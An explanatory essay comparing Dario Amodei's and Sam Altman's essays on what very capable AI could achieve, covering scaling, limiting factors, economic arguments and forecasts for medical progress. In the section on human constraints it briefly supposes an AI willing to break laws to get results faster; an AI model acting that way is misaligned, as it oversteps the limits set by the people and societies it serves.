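# Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on what abundant intelligence can and cannot do

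## The two essays and the terms they use

In autumn 2024, the heads of two leading AI companies each published an essay on what very capable AI could do for the world. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website on 23 September. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in October with "Machines of Loving Grace". Both expect enormous benefits but say that people could squander them. Altman's essay is a brief manifesto, while Amodei's runs to about 14,000 words and tries to work out, field by field, how fast progress could go.

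Their backgrounds partly explain the difference. Altman came from the startup world, where he ran the investment firm Y Combinator. Amodei trained as a scientist. According to EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024), he took a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, did postdoctoral work at Stanford's medical school and became OpenAI's vice president of research, then left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic. His research included building probes to record from small groups of neurons, and his essay is most detailed on biology and neuroscience.

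### What each essay argues

Altman attributes AI's progress to the fact that "deep learning worked". Deep learning means training large artificial neural networks on data until they pick up the patterns in it. He says it improves predictably with scale, so more computing power and data keep making it better at helping people solve hard problems. In the passages Siegler quoted in *An AI Call to Arms* (2024), Altman says that superintelligence may arrive "in a few thousand days", though it could take longer, and that "massive prosperity" will follow, with feats such as fixing the climate eventually becoming commonplace. Before that, according to The Decoder's summary of the essay in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* (2024), people will get AI assistants, tutors and help with healthcare. Altman's main condition is infrastructure. Without enough chips and energy, he says,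 AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich.

The claim about scale is the best supported part of this argument, and Amodei shares it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in 2025, he recalled that researchers first measured the trend when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. But the trend concerns only how well models perform. It doesn't show how quickly better models would lead to a stable climate, and Altman doesn't explain the steps in between. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) called his answers "long on enthusiasm but short on specifics".

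Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) starts roughly where Altman's essay stops. Amodei wrote that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer. He then assumes it has arrived and asks what the following 5 to 10 years might look like "if everything goes right". He covers five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. His best-known forecast is that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that period, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He describes all of this as guesswork, but hopes the guesses are educated.

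His confidence falls as he moves down that list. He expects the same acceleration in neuroscience as in biology, for the same reasons. He is less sure about economic growth, and calls his figure of 20% a year for the developing world a "dream scenario". On peace, he sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, since it can help both sides of a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He admits to having no clear answers about work. In the short run he expects people to stay employed, because they will do whatever part of a job AI does badly. In the long run he thinks AI will become so capable and so cheap that the present economic system stops making sense. Altman, by contrast, grants that labour markets may change significantly but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".

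Altman's estimate of "a few thousand" days was for the arrival of superintelligence. Siegler calculated that 3,000 days, the least the phrase can mean, would run to December 2032, and that anything short of 10,000 days, or February 2052, would still fit. Amodei was estimating when the consequences of something less extreme than superintelligence would arrive, and on what he called an aggressive timeline he put them 7 to 12 years away, or 2031 to 2036. If both men's earliest dates were right, most of the century of medical progress Amodei described would be complete at about the time Altman's superintelligence appeared.

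### Powerful AI and superintelligence

Amodei dislikes the common term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he finds imprecise and laden with hype. By powerful AI he means a model, probably similar in form to today's large language models, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
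- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can therefore order materials or tell people which experiments to run, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would.
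- It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one.

The speed figure described the AI of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Amodei noted that larger models tend to run more slowly, that better chips tend to speed them up, and that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. The number of copies is based on the size of the computing clusters he expected companies to have by about 2027. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people.

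Amodei sums all this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The system is like a country in that it amounts to a population, so it can pursue thousands of lines of research at once. But it runs in a datacenter and acts on the world through a network connection, so it may have to wait for the outside world to respond. For example, a copy that plans an experiment in a minute still has to wait a week for the cells to grow.

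Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay about the risks of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that he expected the country of geniuses within a year or two.

Superintelligence, Altman's usual term, means AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI has described it as "vastly smarter than humans", according to VentureBeat's 2024 report on the essay. Superintelligence is not clearly distinct from powerful AI. Dean Ball, in Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), remarked that others might call Amodei's powerful AI artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence. The two differ in degree, which matters mainly because Amodei doubts that the extra intelligence would add very much. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*,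 he questioned whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses.

### Compute, abundance and alignment

Compute is the capacity to train and run AI, meaning the chips and the electricity to power them. It limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies it can run, which is why Altman wants it cheap and plentiful. He links it to a broader hope for abundance. In a June 2025 essay, excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025), he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Abundant intelligence here means that capable AI work costs so little that the supply of thinking no longer limits what people can attempt.

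Altman's slogan for abundant intelligence is "too cheap to meter". On the day he published "The Intelligence Age", he told Axios that the phrase was an aspiration rather than a literal statement. Ten months later, however, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI was about to deliver intelligence that cheap, and that the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years. That would be a more than 100,000-fold drop over the five years. But a unit of intelligence is a loose measure, and cheaper units may not reduce total spending if people find far more uses for them.

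Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. In describing the benefits of AI, Amodei assumes that this problem, which was unsolved when he wrote, has been solved. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results faster, and that an unaligned one would take the discussion back to risks. Altman said in general terms that people must learn to "navigate the risks", but heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* (2024) reported complaints that he had left out existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

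### Two extremes that Amodei rejects

Amodei rejects two answers to the question of how fast a country of geniuses could change the world. One is that the change would be nearly instant, because superior intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific and practical problem within days or even seconds. He replies that building hardware and running biological experiments take time however clever the planner is, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

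The other possibility is that almost nothing would change, because technological progress is already exhausted, or because it depends on real-world data and social institutions that more intelligence can't speed up. Amodei finds this just as implausible. He says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, particularly if they could direct work in the real world and not just analyse it. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this second possibility as a serious concern, though he doesn't think either fully holds it.

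Cowen's response supports him. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Cowen wrote that he agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress than Amodei did, because he saw human imperfections and present institutional and legal constraints as more binding. Yglesias read a draft, and Amodei credits him with the point that medical inventions usually reach patients once they are developed.

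More radical criticism came from people who expect much faster progress. In the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objected that Amodei seems to assume 5 to 10 years of AI that is only a bit smarter than the smartest humans, without arguing why progress would stop there. AI that kept improving might multiply energy production and build far better computers, which might remove many of the obstacles in the essay. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help to create better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what the improvement achieves. The commenter had read the footnote and was unpersuaded, because it is hard to be confident that nobody could ever find a way around those limits.

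An Anthropic employee in the same discussion took a position in between. Given powerful AI, the employee put the chance of exotic technology, such as structures that capture a star's energy, at around 30 to 40% within Amodei's 5 to 10 years. For the remaining cases, the employee thought the essay described fairly well an outcome better than about four in five of them. So people who share most of Amodei's premises can still disagree widely within the range between his two extremes. Amodei thinks how much intelligence can achieve varies by field, and he proposes to work it out by asking what each task needs besides intelligence.

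### The authors' commercial interest

Both men run companies that sell AI and need a great deal of money to build it. Altman's essay appeared while OpenAI was raising about $6 billion, and Axios pointed out that this gave him plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI could be. The round closed nine days later, and Mathews reported in *IT'S OFFICIAL* (2024) that OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Siegler suspected a political aim as well, since the essay came out just before the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate and called for energy and chips on a scale that requires government help. The Verge Today (2024) treated both essays as marketing for fundraising.

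Amodei opens his essay with four reasons why he and Anthropic usually say little about the benefits of AI. First, market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas work on the risks can change the outcome. Second, companies that dwell on the benefits can sound like propagandists. Third, he dislikes it when AI leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, he thinks a science-fiction tone makes readers take the subject less seriously. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people.

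One LessWrong commenter still called the essay a heavily filtered version of Amodei's beliefs and complained that Anthropic had published nothing comparable on human extinction. Others answered that Amodei had raised existential risk in written testimony to Congress in 2023 and had signed a public statement on it. The Anthropic employee believed that everything in the essay honestly reflected Amodei's views, but granted that it left out the stranger possibilities.

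A chief executive in the middle of a funding round has a motive to publish an optimistic essay whether or not the optimism is justified, so publishing one is weak evidence that it is. The motive also suggests that errors are more likely to be omissions or a choice of the most favorable cases than outright falsehoods. But it doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. The rate at which cells divide doesn't depend on who is raising money, and if Altman says that the price of AI has fallen tenfold a year, anyone can check by comparing old price lists with new ones, so there is no need to reject the claim just because he profits from it.

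The same reasoning gives extra weight to whatever an author says against his own interest. Amodei's doubts about democracy and employment are more credible because they did nothing to help Anthropic sell its models. His essay is also easier to challenge than Altman's. He names the discoveries, delays and rates on which his medical forecast rests, and a biologist can dispute each of them. Altman promises "the discovery of all of physics" without giving any intermediate steps that a physicist could check.

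## What stays scarce when intelligence is plentiful

Amodei judges how fast powerful AI could change a field by asking what the field needs besides intelligence. The idea comes from economics, where inputs such as labour, land and capital are called "factors of production". The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays fixed. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted, Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Suppose it has 100 planes and 60 pilots. Each new pilot puts another plane in the air until there are 100 pilots. After that, planes are the limiting factor, and a 101st pilot has nothing to fly.

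Amodei thinks people should ask about the marginal return to intelligence on a task, meaning how much more they can achieve, and how much sooner, when they add intelligence and nothing else changes. The closest work in economics that he knows of is on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and on the less tangible investments, such as skills and organisation, that make those technologies productive.

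### Five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that could hold back a country of geniuses:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and people take time to reply. Many experiments also have to run in sequence, because each depends on the result of the last. A large project such as curing cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.
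- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, which means that tiny errors in measuring them grow exponentially. One example is three bodies pulling on each other by gravity. Even a very powerful AI could predict such a system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
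- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. Amodei's examples of technologies that work but have had less effect than they could, because of regulation or misplaced fears, are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can unstir a pudding. Chips become unreliable if engineers pack in too many transistors, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

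The complexity limit can be severe. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately offsets about ten doublings, which extends the useful forecast by about 20 days. Measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by only about 40 days.

People could choose to lift the human constraints, unlike the others. These constraints also depend on Amodei's assumption that the AI is aligned, since an AI willing to break the law would face fewer of them. Cowen disagrees with Amodei about this part of the list. The list alone can't settle the disagreement, because Amodei doesn't estimate how much each factor slows a given field.

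He also leaves out the possibility that intelligence itself has a ceiling. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Noahpinion quoted, describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. On this view, increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder, in that beyond some point further improvement hardly matters. Chollet grants that machines would still have greater speed and perfect recall. A ceiling would therefore do little to weaken Amodei's forecast, because a country of geniuses gets most of its advantage from speed and numbers. It would weaken Altman's more, because he expects a great deal from intelligence far beyond the human level.

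### How intelligence gets around the limits

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. A very capable AI might develop ways to learn in a dish what used to require experiments on live animals. It might also help build the bigger accelerator or design a less bureaucratic system of clinical trials. He describes intelligence as increasingly "routing around" the other factors, even if they never disappear, and only physical laws are absolute. The returns to intelligence on the same task can therefore be low over one year and high over twenty, depending on how quickly and in what order the obstacles give way.

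A hypothetical drug project takes ten years, four for thinking and six for experiments that must be done one after another.

| | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | none |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.04 years | 6 years | 6.04 years | 1.7 times |
| Thinking 100 times faster and experiments halved | 0.04 years | 3 years | 3.04 years | 3.3 times |

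Making the thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project only 1.7 times faster. Going from 100 times to a million times would save about two more weeks, while halving the experiments would save three years. So once thinking is fast, the best use of more intelligence is to find ways to run fewer or shorter experiments.

Running many projects in parallel is a separate benefit. A thousand teams could develop a thousand drugs in 6.04 years, but no drug would arrive sooner. Parallel work can still shorten the wait for the first success. If one candidate in ten works, a single team trying them in turn would need ten attempts on average, or about 60 years. Fifty teams starting together would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success after 6.04 years, if their chances were independent and there were enough laboratories and patients for all fifty.

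The example assumes that thinking can't replace experiments at all. It probably can to some extent, since a better scientist chooses better experiments and needs fewer. Economists often describe this with a formula in which a parameter, ρ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applied the formula to AI research, where the inputs are researchers and compute. If ρ were −0.2 and compute stayed fixed, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times.

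Let L be the supply of research effort and K the supply of compute, both equal to 1 today. If the two inputs have equal weight, output is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ). When ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1, output has a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). That ceiling is 2 for ρ = −1, 32 for ρ = −0.2, and 1,024 for ρ = −0.1. Whether unlimited intelligence would double the rate of progress or multiply it a thousandfold can therefore depend on ρ, and the research group Epoch AI, which Forethought quoted, knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

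### Altman's answer: chips and power

Altman's list is much shorter. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters" on human progress, equating them with ideas and the ability to make ideas happen. With plenty of both, and good governance, he thinks people could in theory have anything else. On this view, the shortage to fix is in chips and power, which is why he warned in 2024 that too little infrastructure would make AI "mostly a tool for rich people".

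In the September post "Abundant Intelligence", Altman (2025) proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, though he expected reaching that rate to take years. A gigawatt a week is 52 gigawatts a year, or roughly a tenth of average US electricity demand. He suggested that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor, but that without more compute, people would have to choose between them.

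Amodei used a cancer cure as his example of a project that may have a minimum duration, while Altman used it as an example of something that more compute might make possible. Both can be partly right, since compute might find the cure and the experiments might still take years. But Altman's choice between cancer and tutoring makes sense only if a lack of compute is holding up both, and he doesn't argue that this is true for cancer.

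Altman's best reply is that AI could also expand what people can do physically. In *The Gentle Singularity* he imagines making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, then having them run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, to build more robots, chip plants and datacenters. As datacenter production becomes automatic, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. He put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour a thousand queries would use about 3 cents of electricity. So many robots would relieve many shortages of equipment and labour. They could also run far more experiments at once, but they couldn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for mice to age.

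Altman's remarks elsewhere bring him closer to Amodei. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Cowen asked him what one thing he would want more of to get more compute. He answered "electrons", and expected them to come from natural gas in the short term and from fusion and solar power in the long term. He saw no direct way for AI to make housing cheaper soon. He also expected people to keep preferring a human doctor to a better AI doctor, and thought society might take much longer to get comfortable with AI running organisations than AI would take to become capable of it. Land and trust are therefore scarce in his account too, though he doesn't list them among the fundamental limiters.

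Energy has its own limiting factors. Altman favours fusion, among other energy sources, and has invested in the fusion company Helion. In a 2022 post, he wrote that Helion would need more than scientific progress. It also had to design machines that don't break, build a factory and supply chain that could produce one a day, and work with power grids and governments around the world. More intelligence would help with the engineering, but much of the rest is construction and negotiation.

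Hallam Stevens, a historian of science, disputes the premise that intelligence drove past progress. If institutions, money or political effort were responsible for much of it, a large supply of intelligence may achieve less than Amodei and Altman hope. The objection is more damaging to Altman, who names intelligence as one of only two fundamental limiters, than to Amodei, who expects other obstacles. The recent history of AI gives the objection some support. By Altman's own account, models improved largely because companies spent far more on computing power and data, without AI researchers needing to become much cleverer. But even if intelligence was only one of several causes of past progress, it could still be the one in shortest supply in some fields today.

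### Altman's "Three Observations"

Altman came closest to a quantitative theory in "Three Observations", a post from February 2025. Altman made these claims about the economics of AI:

- The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
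- When intelligence increases linearly, its social and economic value grows super-exponentially, meaning faster than any exponential.

The claim about resources is discouraging by itself, because a logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows tenfold. If raising spending from $100 million to $1 billion makes a model one step more intelligent, the next step costs $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion. Whether those steps are worth paying for depends on how much value each one adds.

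If intelligence I grows with the logarithm of resources R, we can choose units so that I = ln R. If value V grows exponentially with intelligence, then V = e^(kI) for some constant k. Substituting ln R for I gives V = e^(k ln R) = R^k, so value grows exponentially with intelligence but only as a fixed power of resources. If k is ½, 100 times the resources produce only 10 times the value. If k is 1, value grows in proportion to resources, and if k is 2, 100 times the resources produce 10,000 times the value.

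Altman's claim is stronger than all of these. If value grows faster than e^(kI) however large k is, it eventually grows faster than every fixed power of R. With a fixed power, each tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by the same amount, whereas on Altman's claim the multiplier keeps rising. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. That conclusion doesn't require growth this extreme, since a fixed power somewhat above 1 would be enough.

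Altman's evidence is uneven. He supports the link between resources and intelligence with scaling laws, which he says are accurate over many orders of magnitude. But these laws mainly describe how well a model predicts data, and treating that as intelligence is a further assumption. He also says the price per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. GPT-4o launched at about a sixth of GPT-4's price for input text, so the figure better fits the list price of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Prices did fall very fast, but how fast depends on which models one treats as equivalent.

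Altman offers no data for his claim about value. He asks readers to imagine an AI software engineer with the skills of a fairly junior employee, and then a thousand or a million of them. The example shows why many cheap workers could be valuable, but not what a smarter worker is worth. A better argument might be that a model that can do nine-tenths of a task may be nearly useless until it can do the rest, so a small improvement could sometimes add a great deal of value. But a few such jumps wouldn't establish a general law, and no economy with finite resources could forever follow the one he proposes.

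Altman's rising returns and Amodei's limiting factors can both be real, because the two men are measuring different things. Amodei asks how much intelligence adds to one task when the other inputs stay fixed. Altman is talking about total value across the economy, as people find new uses for AI and build more of everything else it needs. A smarter model might do almost nothing to shorten a six-year series of experiments and still create enormous value by making thousands of other projects possible. Altman also expects the impact to be uneven, with some industries changing very little. The two accounts would conflict if a few shared shortages, such as a lack of electricity or regulators' time, held back most uses of AI at once, because value would then level off even as models improved.

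### Why Amodei's confidence varies by field

Amodei's framework also explains why he is surer about medicine than about politics. He thinks inventing treatments has high returns to intelligence, while delivering them depends more on people. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He is somewhat encouraged by past campaigns against disease, such as the eradication of smallpox.

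Economic growth faces more human constraints, including corruption, and is intrinsically quite complex. Amodei doubts that AI could successfully plan a whole economy, and he doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to it even if it could. As a precedent for fast growth, he cites East Asia, where several countries sustained about 10% a year in the 20th century. In his "dream scenario," the developing world grows 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years.

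The arithmetic works only at the slow end of that range. Starting from about $2,000 a head, growth of 20% a year gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is roughly China's level when Amodei wrote. If the 20% refers to the whole economy and the population grows by 2.5% a year, income per head reaches only about $9,700 after ten years. Even that would be an extraordinary improvement, but it requires poor countries to grow at twice the East Asian rate for a decade. Amodei presents it as a goal that people would have to work towards, and doesn't expect it to happen by default.

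Amodei sees no built-in tendency towards progress in peace and democracy, and thinks success there depends on having more intelligence than the opponent. He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition, secure their supply of chips, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips. They could then offer the benefits of AI to countries that join them. This is close to Altman's view that compute is the crucial resource, but Altman mostly writes about making it abundant, while Amodei's plan depends on keeping it scarce for some governments.

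If AI can do 90% of a job, the people who do the remaining 10% become the limiting factor. Amodei expects this to raise their productivity and pay, and to create new jobs that complement AI's strengths. The argument weakens as AI takes over the last 10%. He suspects that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be only a small part of the solution once AI can do the whole job.

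In "Three Observations", Altman worries that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily "get messed up", and he raises the idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He also expects the price of land and other inherently limited resources to rise, perhaps dramatically. A compute budget would be most valuable if compute remains the scarce resource, but if land turns out to be scarcer, much of the gain could go to landowners instead.

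## The case for a century of medical progress in a decade

Amodei's forecast for medicine assumes a "virtual biologist", an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods and directing experiments much as a professor directs graduate students. He says the most common misunderstanding of his argument is to picture AI as a tool for analysing data, which can't be better than the data people give it. He bases his case for a tenfold speed-up on claims about where progress in biology comes from, what limits it, how much of the work can run in parallel, and why clinical trials are slow.

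### A few tools drive most progress

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these "arguably" drive more than half of progress in the field. Most are ways of measuring or altering living things. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes; optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from discoveries like these.

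He offers no data for the figure of one half, but one of his sharpest critics, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, accepts the general picture. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Wolf put the rate of such breakthroughs at one or two a year and called the rest of science "mostly noise".

But a powerful tool doesn't guarantee fast medical progress. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, a drop of about 140,000-fold, and medicine did not speed up nearly as much. The science editor Niko McCarty gave those prices in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei published in November 2024, and wrote that people have become much better at reading DNA than at understanding it. He also sees large gains in small improvements. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, so making a common laboratory method 10% faster could save millions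 of hours a year.

### Whether skill limits discovery

Amodei gives several reasons to think that more talent would bring more of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the successful projects were small or began as afterthoughts, so money alone doesn't explain them. Some discoveries could also have come years earlier. He writes that biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

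Each of these facts has another possible explanation. A scientist with one famous discovery attracts more money and better students, which improves the chance of another. People remember the small projects that succeeded and forget the many that failed. CRISPR also looks simpler in hindsight than it was. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't work out that they belonged to an immune system until the mid-2000s, and the gene-editing work followed in 2012. Researchers therefore spent much of the 25 years finding out what CRISPR did, which took data and experiments.

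Amodei's example of mRNA vaccines is also awkward for his argument. He says the scientific community failed to support their inventor for years, so the idea already existed but lacked backing. A country of geniuses might help, because an AI doesn't need a grant or a career to pursue an unfashionable idea, but somebody would still have to give it a laboratory.

Amodei's best evidence that skill matters is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It succeeded where decades of careful physics modelling had not, although he grants that it is a narrow tool.

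Wolf objects that AI may have the wrong kind of skill. He was a star student who became, by his own account, a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks today's training methods give AI the same weakness and will produce "yes-men on servers" instead of a country of geniuses. He told Fortune (2025) that in science, "asking the question is the hard part," and he sees CRISPR as an example of someone asking a question that the textbooks didn't suggest.

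Part of Wolf's argument is now out of date. He wrote that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, but in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In December, Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (December 2026).

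Wolf had said in advance, though, that he expected AI to produce extremely elegant proofs and wouldn't count them as paradigm shifts. People posed both problems long before AI solved them, so his doubt that AI can ask original questions still stands. But Amodei may not need AI to ask many. Biologists have wanted sharper microscopes and more accurate gene editors for decades, and an AI that could only solve problems people had already posed would still deliver much of what is on Amodei's list.

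### Parallel work and the laboratory

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, do not, and that scientists could make hundreds of them if they were better at connecting what people already know. If so, millions of copies of an AI could pursue them all at once.

The copies would need somewhere to do experiments. McCarty points out that cloning DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. Making a single human gene costs several hundred dollars, and the price of synthetic DNA stopped falling around 2020. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. Robots won't easily take over the work either. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A robot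 would have to notice an unexpected oily film to catch that.

Amodei and McCarty agree that slow experiments and poor data are serious obstacles and that AI would help with them. They disagree mostly about which comes first. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can reach its potential, whereas Amodei expects AI to invent them. A little evidence now supports Amodei. The Chinese finance site JRJ's *Vertex executive chairman says AI curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years is nonsense* (2026) reports that Claude helped researchers cut the time needed to purify one protein particle from about three days to 90 minutes. McCarty can point to Anthropic's biology lab, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), since the company wouldn't need one if it could do its biology on a computer.

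Running more projects may also not produce more successes, as Jeffrey Leiden, who chairs Vertex Pharmaceuticals, argued in *Vertex's executive chairman* (2026). He put Vertex's success rate in drug trials at over 70%, against 10% to 20% for the industry. If fifty teams all misunderstand a disease in the same way, all fifty will fail. But Leiden's figures also support Amodei's case, because if choosing projects well can raise the success rate that much, the returns to intelligence are high. Vertex made its name in cystic fibrosis, which has a known genetic cause, so other companies may not be able to match its rate in diseases that nobody understands.

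### Why tenfold, and why not a century in a year

If biologists make one major discovery a year and AI raises that to ten, then 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 discoveries, as many as they would make in 50 to 100 years without it. Amodei's premises suggest that a large speed-up is possible, but they don't determine its size, so the tenfold figure is a guess.

The forecast also depends heavily on his claim that the rest of medicine follows from the tools. Suppose the tools account for half of all progress and that half speeds up tenfold, while the other half continues at today's rate. Ten years would then bring 50 years' worth of progress from the first half and five from the second, for a total of 55, which is still within his range. But suppose each advance requires discovering a tool and then turning the advance into a treatment, and the two steps take equally long. Making only the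 discovery ten times faster would make the whole process 1.8 times faster, so ten years would bring only 18 years of progress.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. This is because, as with the hypothetical drug project, parallel work produces more results but doesn't produce any of them sooner. A technique that needs five successive six-month rounds of animal experiments can't be ready within a year. A century of progress in one year would require almost everything to work the first time.

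### Clinical trials

Clinical trials seem an obvious obstacle to such rapid progress. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay in trials but thinks much of it comes from drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking.

The statistics support Amodei on the size of trials. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal spread between patients. A trial of a weak drug with d = 0.1 needs 1,600 patients in each group, while a trial of a drug five times as strong needs only 64.

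Amodei's example of fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators cleared in nine months and, he thinks, could arguably have cleared in two. He allows roughly a year for a drug that works very well. But the vaccines had unusual advantages. Researchers had already spent decades on mRNA and years on related coronaviruses, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was also spreading so quickly that enough volunteers caught it within months to show the difference between vaccine and placebo.

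Preventing a slow disease is much harder to demonstrate. If a drug given at 50 is supposed to prevent Alzheimer's at 75, even a perfect drug will look no better than a placebo until people in the placebo group start to fall ill. Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell and animal models that predict more accurately what will happen in people. For ageing, he wants biological markers that remain reliable even when drugs are designed to improve a patient's readings. Such markers would shorten later trials, but someone would first have to show that improving the readings prevents the disease, which could take years if the disease is slow.

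### Whether research is where the value lies

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argued that AI will create far more value by doing ordinary work than through research and development. They estimated that R&D accounted for only about a fifth of US labour productivity growth since 1988, or 0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year. They also expected AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it could do a scientist's. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform need abstract reasoning alone, and that just one of those six is among the five most important.

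Productivity is a poor measure of medical progress, because a retired person who avoids Alzheimer's adds almost nothing to output per hour. Amodei could be right about health even if AI companies earned most of their money from office work. The list of tasks is more relevant to his argument, although his definition of powerful AI already includes several of the missing skills, such as managing long projects and directing people.

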